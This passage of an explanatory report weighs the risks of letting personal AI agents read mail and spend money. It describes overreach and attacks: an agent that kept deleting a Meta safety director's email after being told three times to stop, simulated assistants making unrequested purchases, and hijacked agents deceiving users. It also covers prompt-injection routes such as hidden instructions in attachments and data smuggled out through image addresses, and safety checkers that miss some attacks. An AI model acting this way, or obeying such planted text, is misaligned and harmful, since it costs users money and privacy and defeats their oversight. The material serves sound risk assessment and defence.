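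Self-hosted agents are harder to study because no company holds the records. Researchers could recruit volunteers and put a fake password in each agent's files. Any attempt to log in with it would reveal a theft that the owner had missed. If 3,000 volunteers went a year without such an attempt, the yearly rate of these thefts would, with 95% confidence, be below about one in 1,000 for people like them. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 volunteers. The study would also need a comparison group of people without agents, because their passwords get stolen too, and the difference between the groups would show how much risk the agent adds.

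## How to weigh likelihood, damage and benefit in one assessment

Nobody knows how many attacks reach an ordinary inbox, but people still have to decide whether to connect theirs to an agent. They can decide reasonably well with rough estimates if they know which ones matter most and how wrong each could be.

### What belongs in the assessment

The table answers eight questions for the retired teacher and the solicitor.

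| Question | Retired teacher | Solicitor |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read and do? | Read bills and newsletters, spend up to $200 | Read clients' papers, move the firm's money |
| Whose words does it read? | Suppliers, shops, anyone who has the address | Clients, opponents, strangers, the authors of six skills |
| Who might attack this user? | Criminals who write to thousands of people | The same criminals, and anyone who wants a client's file |
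| Can the damage be undone? | Mostly | A payment perhaps, a leak never |
| How soon would the user notice? | When she next checks her card account | Possibly never, if someone copies a file |
| Who else could be hurt? | Almost nobody | Every client |
| What is the benefit? | A few hours a month, fewer late bills | More time for paid work |
| What would happen without the agent? | She pays the bills herself | A secretary does the work |

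Asking how each attacker would get in helps a user work out who might attack. Jin and colleagues list the ways into OpenClaw. An outsider can message the agent, write something it will read, publish a harmful skill or impersonate one of the owner's devices. Someone who shares the agent can also plant instructions. Each of these attacks has preconditions, so a user can rule some out. If the teacher installs no skills and shares the agent with nobody, she can rule out harmful skills and instructions planted by someone who shares it.

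Whether damage can be undone often depends on how soon the user notices it. A bank may be able to stop a mistaken payment within the hour but not a month later. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) warns that an assistant could disclose sensitive information before its owner realises anything is wrong. Clear records can at least help users spot unwanted payments. According to Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), purchases that an agent makes through Link, the company's payment wallet, appear on statements under a label beginning "LNKAGNT", so a user can find them all quickly.

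Assessors can easily overlook what would happen without the agent. If an agent pays one bill in 200 wrongly and its owner used to forget one in 50, the agent has reduced the number of errors.

### Scoring an OpenClaw set-up with MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to turn such a list into scores. It adapts SP 800-30, a general guide to risk assessment from the US standards agency NIST. The assessor starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes, which avoids spending time on flaws that couldn't hurt anyone.

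The method's worked example is an imaginary software developer who works alone and runs an online booking service. The developer gives OpenClaw orders over Telegram, lets it answer customers' emails, and has given it full access to the database of customers, bookings and invoices. The assessor first maps where data enters and leaves this set-up and lists what needs protecting, which produces seven assets and nine harmful scenarios.

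The assessor then rates the impact of each scenario. Impact is low if recovery is quick, moderate if it takes effort and extra resources, and high if it is slow or impossible. Eight of the nine scenarios rate high.

For each scenario, the assessor draws an attack tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the ways to cause it below. In one scenario, a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records and has to both mislead the model and get the data out. The tree lists possible routes under each of these objectives. The customer could mislead the model with instructions hidden in an email attachment. The data could then leave by email, through a network command, or inside the address of an image that the developer's Telegram app loads automatically.

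Each route gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high. The rating depends on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and whether existing protections would stop the attempt. The assessor combines the ratings in two steps:

1. For each objective, take the rating of the easiest route, because an attacker will choose it.
2. Across the objectives, take the lowest of those ratings, because the attacker must achieve all of them.

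The result is the likelihood of the scenario. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk score is likelihood times impact, so it ranges from 1 to 9. The table shows three of the scenarios, all with an impact of 3.

| Scenario | Protection | Model misled or mistaken | Harmful step succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen | None added | High | High | 3 × 3 = **9** |
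| Customer data stolen | Network sandbox | High | High | 3 × 3 = **9** |
| Customer data stolen | Sandbox, email allow-list and output filtering | High | Low | 1 × 3 = **3** |
| Booking service overloaded | None added | High | High | 3 × 3 = **9** |
| Booking service overloaded | Limits on database queries | High | Low | 1 × 3 = **3** |
| Records corrupted by mistake | None added | Moderate | High | 2 × 3 = **6** |
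| Records corrupted by mistake | Read-only database access | Moderate | Low | 1 × 3 = **3** |

The sandbox blocks network commands, but the theft score stays the same because OpenClaw sends email and Telegram messages from outside the sandbox, and an attacker can use those to get data out. The score falls only when the developer also restricts who can receive the agent's emails and filters out web addresses that contain hidden data. The model is still as easy to mislead as before, because its job includes reading customers' emails.

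The corruption scenario can happen without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent leaves out the word "unpaid". It cancels every booking of that age, customers receive false notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed purchases. An agent with read-only access to the database can't do this.

Read-only access would also stop the agent from cancelling the bookings that the developer did want to cancel. MATRA doesn't score benefit, so this loss doesn't appear in the result. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it. The agent could then still cancel bookings, but confirming each change would take up the developer's time.

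### How much the scores can tell

The scores are ranks, so a score of 9 does not mean three times the risk of a score of 3, and the developer could not use them to decide whether a protection is worth $500. A high-impact scenario also cannot score below 3, however good the protections are. A theft that happens once in ten years and one that happens once in ten thousand years could both score 3.

The score of 6 for accidental corruption depends on a debatable choice. The researchers rated the impact of corrupted records as high if an attacker causes the corruption and moderate if it happens by accident, but their method uses the higher rating for the whole scenario. With a moderate impact rating, the accident would score 4, or 2 with read-only access. Read-only access helps with either rating, but the moderate rating would make the accident look less urgent compared with the other scenarios.

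Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. An attack tree contains only the routes that the assessor thinks of or finds in published catalogues. The likelihoods are expert judgements, which the researchers would like to calibrate with test results or records from real use. They have tried the method on only one agent, and it doesn't cover threats specific to privacy, which matter when a mailbox contains other people's messages.

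They also warn that their rule may underestimate the risk when there are several moderate routes. Suppose there are three ways to get data out, each with an independent 50% chance of working. An attacker who tries all three succeeds 87.5% of the time, but the rule counts only the best route and gives 50%. They therefore recommend looking at the whole set of routes as well as the final score. The rule can also overestimate the risk. If misleading the model and getting the data out each have an independent 50% chance, both happen 25% of the time, but the rule again gives 50%.

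MATRA is most useful for comparing protections on the same set-up. The teacher could do a small version by writing down one harm, the steps it requires and the easiest way to carry out each step. A precaution won't help much if it leaves another easy way to carry out the same step.

### A household calculation in dollars

A household needs to measure risk and benefit in the same unit to compare them. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

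Suppose an agent reads 20 messages a day from outsiders, or 7,300 a year. Of the attacks among them, 5% succeed, and each success costs $5,000. The expected loss is the average over many such households:

*expected yearly loss = messages × share that are attacks × success rate × cost of a success*

If one message in 100,000 is an attack, the expected loss is 7,300 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × $5,000, or about $18 a year. The figures in the last column of the table apply if containment (limits enforced outside the model) caps each loss at $200.

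| Share of messages that are attacks | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss | Expected loss with a $200 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00365 | **$18** | $0.73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0365 | **$183** | $7.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.365 | **$1,825** | $73 |

The agent also makes mistakes. If it does 500 tasks a year and one in 5,000 goes wrong at a cost of $1,000, mistakes cost $100 a year on average. But the agent saves 50 hours a year, which is worth $1,000 at $20 an hour.

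The household gains a net $882 at the lowest attack rate. At the highest, it loses a net $925 without the cap but gains $827 with it. The agent stops being worthwhile when about one message in 2,000 is an attack, or about one in 80 with the cap.

The share of messages that are attacks and the success rate of those attacks therefore matter most in the formula. Laboratories can measure the success rate, but the share of attacks has the weakest evidence of any input. The available counts of attacks differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and none covers ordinary inboxes.

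At the highest rate in the table, a household would have about a 31% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. That can't be true of typical Muse users, whose yearly rate of noticeable losses is probably well below one in 100, but it might be true of someone an attacker has singled out.

At the lowest attack rate, mistakes cost more than five times as much as attacks. But the mistake figure may be too high. It implies that about one household in ten suffers a $1,000 mistake each year, and somebody would probably have noticed if so many users had lost that much in cash. The rate is easier to believe if the $1,000 includes things like a missed flight or a week spent reconstructing deleted records. If agents made one such mistake in 50,000 tasks, mistakes would cost only $10 a year, less than attacks. A user can't settle this by watching her own agent, because 500 tasks a year are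 far too few to measure such rare mistakes.

### What the user can control

The household can limit the damage an attack does, even though it can't change how many criminals write to it. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can apply to one task, one service, one transaction or a set period. For example, a user might let the agent pay one supplier this week and nobody afterwards.

The $200 cap works only if it covers every way to lose money. A card with a $200 limit isn't enough if the agent can also read the mailbox where the bank sends password resets. The limit also doesn't reduce the harm from a leaked medical letter.

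Containment can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the limits stop the agent from doing a fifth of its work, so that it saves 40 hours instead of 50 and the household loses $200 of benefit. At one attack in 1,000 messages, the limits prevent $1,752 of expected loss, far more than the $200 they cost. At one in 100,000 they prevent about $18, so on averages alone the household would be better off without them. The break-even rate is about one attack in 8,760 messages. A spending limit that blocks no tasks is worth having at any of these rates.

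Time spent watching the agent also reduces the benefit. Eight minutes a day is about 49 hours a year, nearly everything the agent saves.

### When the average is the wrong guide

The $18 loss is an average across households. At the lowest rate, about one household in 274 loses $5,000 in a given year and the others lose nothing. A family with savings can absorb a $5,000 loss and may reasonably go by the average.

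A chance of about one in 11,000 of losing $200,000 has the same average loss of $18, but losing that much would bring a household with $210,000 close to ruin. To account for this, Daniel Bernoulli assumed in 1738 that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already has. On that assumption, the household should be willing to pay about $58 a year to remove the risk, roughly three times the average loss. It should pay only about $18 to remove the one-in-274 chance of losing $5,000.

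Bernoulli's adjustment is small, and it still assumes that the household knows the probability. If the real chance is one in 500, the average loss is $400 a year and the household should pay about $1,280. Misjudging the probability of an unlikely catastrophe is therefore expensive, and nobody has the data to rule out that mistake.

A user can sensibly start by listing the losses she couldn't recover from, such as losing her savings or her job, and removing the access that makes them possible, whatever their estimated likelihood. She can then judge the remaining uses by their average harm and benefit. The teacher has no access to remove at the first step, because her worst loss is $200 and an unpleasant morning. The solicitor has to remove the agent's access to his clients' papers and the firm's bank account, which rules out most of what he wanted the agent for.

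Harm to other people is harder to include in the calculation, because the solicitor can't accept a risk on his clients' behalf. It works better as a limit on what he may connect to the agent than as another harm to subtract from the benefit.

### Who pays in the United States

The household calculation counted the full $5,000 as lost, with no refund. That would greatly overstate the loss from ordinary card theft, but it may be right for a payment made by an agent.

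Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits a customer's losses from a stolen card to $50 if she reports the theft promptly, and the limit rises if she reports it late, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. But the law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who gives her credentials to an agent is responsible for what it does. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that she authorized the payment even if the agent exceeded her instructions. Her responsibility ends once she tells the bank that she has withdrawn the agent's authority.

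Other readings are less certain. The banks' trade association, CBA, writes only that the limit "may not apply" when agents are involved. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks could unwittingly take on the risk of agents' errors. The law is also less clear when a thief copies a card number from the agent and uses it himself. That looks more like ordinary fraud, because the customer never gave the thief anything.

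Credit cards protect the customer more. A payment still counts as authorized if the agent appeared to have authority, but the customer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that she never authorized a ticket she couldn't use. Business accounts have less protection. If the bank follows the agreed security procedure in good faith, a payment is generally binding even if nobody authorized it.

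Another American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, may help with mistakes. Under the Act, which 49 states have adopted, an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that the user may cancel if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that companies can't remove this right by contract. An approval prompt gives her that opportunity, so it protects the company as well as the user, because she will find it harder to cancel a purchase she confirmed without reading.

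Banks have meanwhile been rewriting their terms. Wells Fargo's new section on AI agents, which took effect on 24 November, treats an agent's transactions as "authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Citi's revised terms go further and make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Such terms can't waive rights that the federal law on electronic transfers gives consumers, so they matter most where that law is unclear.

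Some banks also restrict agents' access to accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though certain services may still read account data. Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is liable, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

The banks have a legitimate problem, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer allowed, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains. They also have commercial reasons for caution. Albu reports their concern that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest, and Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026) notes that large American banks are building their own AI assistants. California is examining whether major banks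 are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### Who pays in Britain

British customers can seek a refund in two ways, but a payment by a misled agent may not qualify for either. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December by the London think tank RUSI, gives the hypothetical example of a tiny business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

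The first route covers payments that the customer did not authorize. But she can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that she authorized the agent to pay invoices. She can reply that she never agreed to payments dictated by a fraudster. Her case is probably stronger if she let the agent pay only existing suppliers, using verified bank details, than if she let it choose whom to pay.

The other route is the refund scheme for people tricked into making a bank transfer. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, but it defines the fraud as deceiving "a consumer". The rules don't specify what happens when a fraudster deceives only software. The owner would have a better claim if the agent had shown her the forged invoice and she had approved the payment, because the fraudster would then have deceived a person.

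Suing the maker of the agent would also be difficult. Britain has no liability regime specific to AI, and its strict rules on defective products generally don't extend to AI services (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The European Union's new product liability directive does treat AI systems as products, but it doesn't cover money lost solely through a payment error.

### The terms of Muse and dots

Stripe said at Muse's launch that Muse's one-time cards limit the size of a loss because each card works only for the purchase whose total the user has approved.

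Under Stripe's terms, users are responsible for everything their agent buys, even if the cause was a bug, a "hallucination" or a misread instruction, unless Stripe itself had a technical failure. A purchase by a connected agent doesn't count as an "Unauthorized Transaction" under Stripe's own protection for American consumers. Stripe also generally limits its liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, and requires American users to settle disputes by individual arbitration.

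PPC Land found a help page that limits Link's purchase protections to between £250 and £1,000 per claim. Muse was available only in the United States, but the page gave the limits in pounds and carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region, so American users can't rely on those figures.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their dots do, for supervising them appropriately and for all transactions. A user who finds an error must promptly raise it with her bank or payment provider. If she banks with Wells Fargo, its terms will treat her as having authorized the payment. A court might still refuse to enforce a company's grossly unfair disclaimer, and Goodwin regards disputes between users and agent providers as unsettled. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

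For a household, who bears the loss can matter as much as the attack rate. If a thief takes $5,000 with a stolen debit card and the customer reports it in time, she loses at most $50. If she loses the same amount through her agent and nobody refunds it, she loses the full $5,000. At one attack in 100,000 messages, her expected loss is 18 cents a year in the first case and $18 in the second. Until the law on such losses is clearer, an American user should count the full amount. She would also do better to give the agent a credit card with a low limit than access to her bank account, and to set the agent's spending limits in the product's settings, where there is a record of what she allowed.

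## Whether users can supervise an agent by approving its actions

Nearly everyone who would let an agent into a personal account relies on approval prompts somewhere, as Meta does in its Rule of Two and Muse. The user is a natural last check because she knows things no filter can look up, such as whether she has changed electricity supplier. Prompts also take developers little effort to add, and they leave responsibility with the user.

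An approval prompt will protect the retired teacher from a forged $140 bill only if it appears before the money is sent. It must appear even when the agent no longer has the instruction to ask. It must show the account that will actually receive the money, and she must read it. Refusing must also be easy, because people who have to abandon the whole errand to refuse will soon start approving everything.

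### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue was the Meta safety director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February. The agent ran on a Mac mini and had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, it was archiving old email from some accounts when she gave it another request. In her own description, which Willison (2026) reposted, she told it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

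This inbox was far larger than the test one. A language model can process only so much text at a time, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent apparently retained the task of clearing old email without the condition attached to it.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, a Meta executive asked her OpenClaw agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

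Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake", but trying the agent on a small inbox first was a sensible precaution. It failed because the small inbox never triggered compaction, so weeks of success did not show how the agent would behave with a bigger one.

Yue never received an approval prompt, so the incident isn't evidence that people ignore them. She had asked the agent to get her approval, but that request was only text for the model to read. A barrier works outside the model. For example, the mailbox could let the agent read messages but not delete them, or a separate program could hold every deletion until the user clicks to approve it. Compaction can't remove either barrier, which is one reason to follow IMDA's advice that software should enforce approval.

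Afterwards the agent saved a new rule in its memory, which was another instruction. OpenClaw's developers made a more robust change by adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, to the phrases that halt the agent, according to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). A phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "do not do that to my inbox" might still have no effect.

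### How often people refuse

Even an enforced prompt works only if the user pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the prompts switched off. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

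Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

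Most owners of personal agents don't write code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is closer to their situation because its participants came from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

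Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the results for the plainest prompt and for one that summarized the action's consequences.

| Experiment | Supervisors | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
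| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | **13.6%** |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-specialists | 7 of 18 | **59.6%** |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | **45.0%** |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | **75.8%** |

The tasks are too different to compare strictly, but people did worst where bad requests were rarest. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005 among people searching images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A household's agent might make one harmful request in thousands, so Anthropic's discouraging figure is the best guide in this respect.

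The figure may still be too low for people protecting their own inboxes. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which has also been a problem in studies of browser warnings. In a 2007 study, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make its automatic checker the default.

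Users who pay attention can still miss problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but not in a way that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people usually missed the defect as on tasks where people usually found it. The teacher could similarly check the amount on a forged bill carefully but never compare the account number.

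Supervising an agent can still work better than doing the task alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes 22 people using websites designed to manipulate them, sometimes alone and sometimes while watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent. They avoided a harmful default setting in 80% of supervised attempts and 33% of solo ones. Some of this difference was due to Operator, which was the most careful of the six agents tested. When the site disguised information, they avoided the manipulation in only 33% of supervised attempts and 20% of solo ones. Supervisors tended to focus on the agent's path and notice less of what was around it.

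### Why people heed some warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested security specialists' long-held assumption that users click through any warning, using records of 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings. Users continued past only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify that a site was genuine, they continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

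Design probably explains much, but not all, of that last gap. Chrome blocked certain important sites when their certificates were faulty, which removed some of the warnings people would have been most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox could also remember a user's decision, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but continued to a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The repetition may also have made people pay less attention. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but the extra click did not seem to help.

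The malware warnings were almost always right, but many warnings about unverified sites were false alarms caused by badly configured servers. A request for approval before an agent files each email is more like one of those false alarms. Technical skill didn't seem to protect people. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, ignored 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users.

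### What each remedy leaves uncovered

An agent could ask less often and save prompts for actions that the user can't undo. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can make an agent less safe, because the reviewer tires and an attacker can flood her with prompts. But fewer prompts didn't improve oversight in another of Yan's groups, where a model approved routine actions by itself and cut the prompts from 18 to 10. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who saw every prompt. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

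Letting users set their own rules did worse. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Rules also depend on software that can recognize a dangerous action, and the model Yan tested for this failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

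Harm can also build up through steps that each look harmless. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

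Better previews address that problem. With Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt, participants approved 55% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%, and adding a short summary that linked the relevant steps and stated their consequences reduced it to 24%. The last improvement could be due to chance, but the trend across all four prompts is clear. Participants also refused slightly more legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 for the plain prompt. At 18 prompts a day, decisions with the summary would take about 61 hours a year, more than the 50 hours the agent saved in the household calculation. At three prompts a week, they would take about an hour and a half a year.

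If the agent writes the preview of an action that the user is asked to approve, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can choose the wording. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 2.7% of 303 participants correctly identified deception by a compromised agent. A separate program should therefore record what the agent does and write the preview. The preview should also describe the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damaged files, and 31 of them involved prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Even a perfect preview would not reveal that a bill was forged, because it would show an ordinary payment of $140.

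Asking users to approve a plan at the start seems to suit them better than asking about each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people on live websites and found that agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision. This supervision did less to help people stop a problematic action once the action was visible. The plan may also have to change once the agent has read the mail, as with CaMeL.

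Delays and undo buttons let users correct mistakes they didn't foresee, provided they notice them in time. Yue's agent was moving messages to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps them for 30 days, so the trash could protect her email better than her instruction had. Holding a bank transfer overnight would give the teacher time to check the account number. But a delay only helps if someone checks, and an undo button can't recall a leaked message. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether users could recover from an action, which would help them decide which prompts to spend time on.

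A spending cap works even if the user is asleep. Among people asked to approve each of Yan's actions, about a third accepted the $25 lounge pass, and about a third accepted $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested. A cap might not stop either purchase, but it would limit the total if the agent kept making them. It has to apply to all spending over a period, since an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. A cap does not protect private mail.

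The remaining option is a second model that checks the agent's actions, as in dots. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers. The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so letting either veto a command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. After the safety company Apollo Research helped strengthen the checker, the checker still missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks.

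Anthropic began making this checker the default for subscribers in most of its Claude apps in late October, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. A checker can miss the same problems as the agent, and if it refers doubtful cases to the user, safety again depends on her paying attention. Yan's checker flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them.

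### How much credit approval deserves

An assessment should give no credit to an instruction such as "ask me first" unless software outside the model enforces it. An enforced approval prompt that appears many times a day should get very little credit, perhaps the 5 to 17% that Anthropic measured. A rare prompt with an independent preview might stop half or more of the bad actions that reach it, but that estimate is probably too high because it comes from short experiments in which bad requests were common.

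A cap on losses protects a household more than approval prompts do, even under the more generous estimate of how many attacks users refuse. In the household calculation, an attack rate of one in 10,000 messages gave an expected loss of $183 a year. If every successful attack triggered a prompt, a user who refused 13.6% of those prompts would reduce the loss to $158, and one who refused 59.6% would reduce it to $74. A $200 cap on each loss would reduce it to $7.30 without requiring the user to review any prompts.

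Approval is therefore reasonable as an extra protection against losses the user could bear, but a loss she couldn't bear needs some other protection too. The solicitor can't justify reconnecting his clients' papers by promising to read every prompt. The teacher can keep her $200 limit, let the agent pay known suppliers at account numbers she has already verified, and have it ask only when a payee or an account number is new. She would then see a few prompts a year, and each would give her a good reason to find an old bill and compare the numbers.

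## How practitioners explain the remaining risk to non-specialists

The retired teacher can't examine Muse's virtual machine before she connects her mailbox. She has to rely on what the maker, a government agency or a security company tells her, often in a few sentences. A useful explanation would cover what could happen, how likely it is, how much she could lose, what she can do about it, and what the speaker doesn't know. She needs the first four for even a rough version of the household calculation, and the fifth to judge how far to trust the rest.

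### What Meta told users and engineers

In its public announcement on launch day, Meta called Muse "secure" and "private", with protections "that no other agent provides", and said people needed no technical experience to use it. Meta listed useful controls, including a setting for whether Muse can only read email or also send it, and a record of everything Muse had done and planned to do. But Meta did not mention anything that could go wrong, so readers had little reason to choose the read-only email setting, which makes Muse less helpful.

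Sheasha's post for engineers admitted that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". He expected Meta's safety systems to make these mistakes rarer and less damaging, but did not say compared with what. He wanted readers to know how much they could trust Muse, but his post takes 20 minutes to read and assumes some knowledge of Linux. It makes sense to keep the technical detail for engineers, but readers need no technical knowledge to understand the sentence about mistakes, which would have fitted easily into the public announcement.

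Meta's stronger warning became public on 25 September, 17 days after the launch. Reuters linked it to the bug-bounty flaw, which could have exposed a user's emails and files. Eastmoney's *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, explains that the attack worked only if the user clicked "Allow" in a security pop-up, for example after following a malicious link. Meta's remedy was a more prominent alert that appears when Muse recognizes that the user is about to open a malicious site. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) says the change was already live, whereas Reuters and Eastmoney describe it as still to come.

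This kind of alert has a clear advantage over a launch announcement because it concerns a particular site and appears when the user has a decision to make. But it can't appear for a malicious site that Muse fails to recognize, and users may assume a site is safe if they see no alert. None of the three outlets quotes the new wording, so their readers can't tell whether it mentions the risk to emails and files.

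Meta also stressed that the user had to click through a warning before the attack could work. This is true and relevant, but it isn't very reassuring, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. Eastmoney reports that Meta later lowered its internal rating of the flaw from SEV-2 to SEV-3, but users can't tell from either rating whether anyone read their mail.

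### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

OpenAI has been more open about the limits of its defences. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) reported the remark in Fortune, in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, along with some experts' view that the risks are "a feature not a bug".

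Two weeks earlier, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave security professionals a similar forecast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one programmers found for SQL injection.

OpenAI's position has hardly changed since. In March, it reported in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation of people, and relied less on crude commands to ignore the user. It still acknowledged a remaining risk when dots began logging in to websites in December.

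These statements are candid, and the evidence so far supports them, but they address whether a complete cure exists, which is a question researchers ask. Burglary is also unsolved, and people still consider how common it is when they choose where to live. Attacks can become much less likely to work while the problem remains unsolved, as happened in Anthropic's browser tests. Someone who hears only "never fully solved" could reasonably conclude that nothing had improved. A hurried reader could also underestimate the risk by taking "unlikely" to describe the chance of an attack rather than the chance that an attack succeeds.

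OpenAI describes what could happen through examples that are easy to picture. In one, an email gets the agent to forward tax documents to a stranger while it is summarizing unread mail. In OpenAI's short explainer on the subject, the agent sends bank statements. In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email makes it send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. However, the resignation attack came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, which could read the agent's private reasoning, as outsiders can't. The example is therefore better evidence that such an attack is possible than that it is likely.

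David C, writing for the NCSC, gives the most useful guidance on how large the loss could be. The NCSC advises developers to imagine that the attacker directly controls every tool the agent can use, and to take the worst result as the possible impact. If the system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after protections are in place, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. A home user could apply this rule without understanding language models. If she wouldn't let the writer of an email send messages from her account, the agent shouldn't be able to send messages while it reads that email.

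That advice is hard for home users to find because David C wrote the article for professionals, and most of it is about software design. Consumers could use one line unchanged, the warning to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### More advice than anyone can rank

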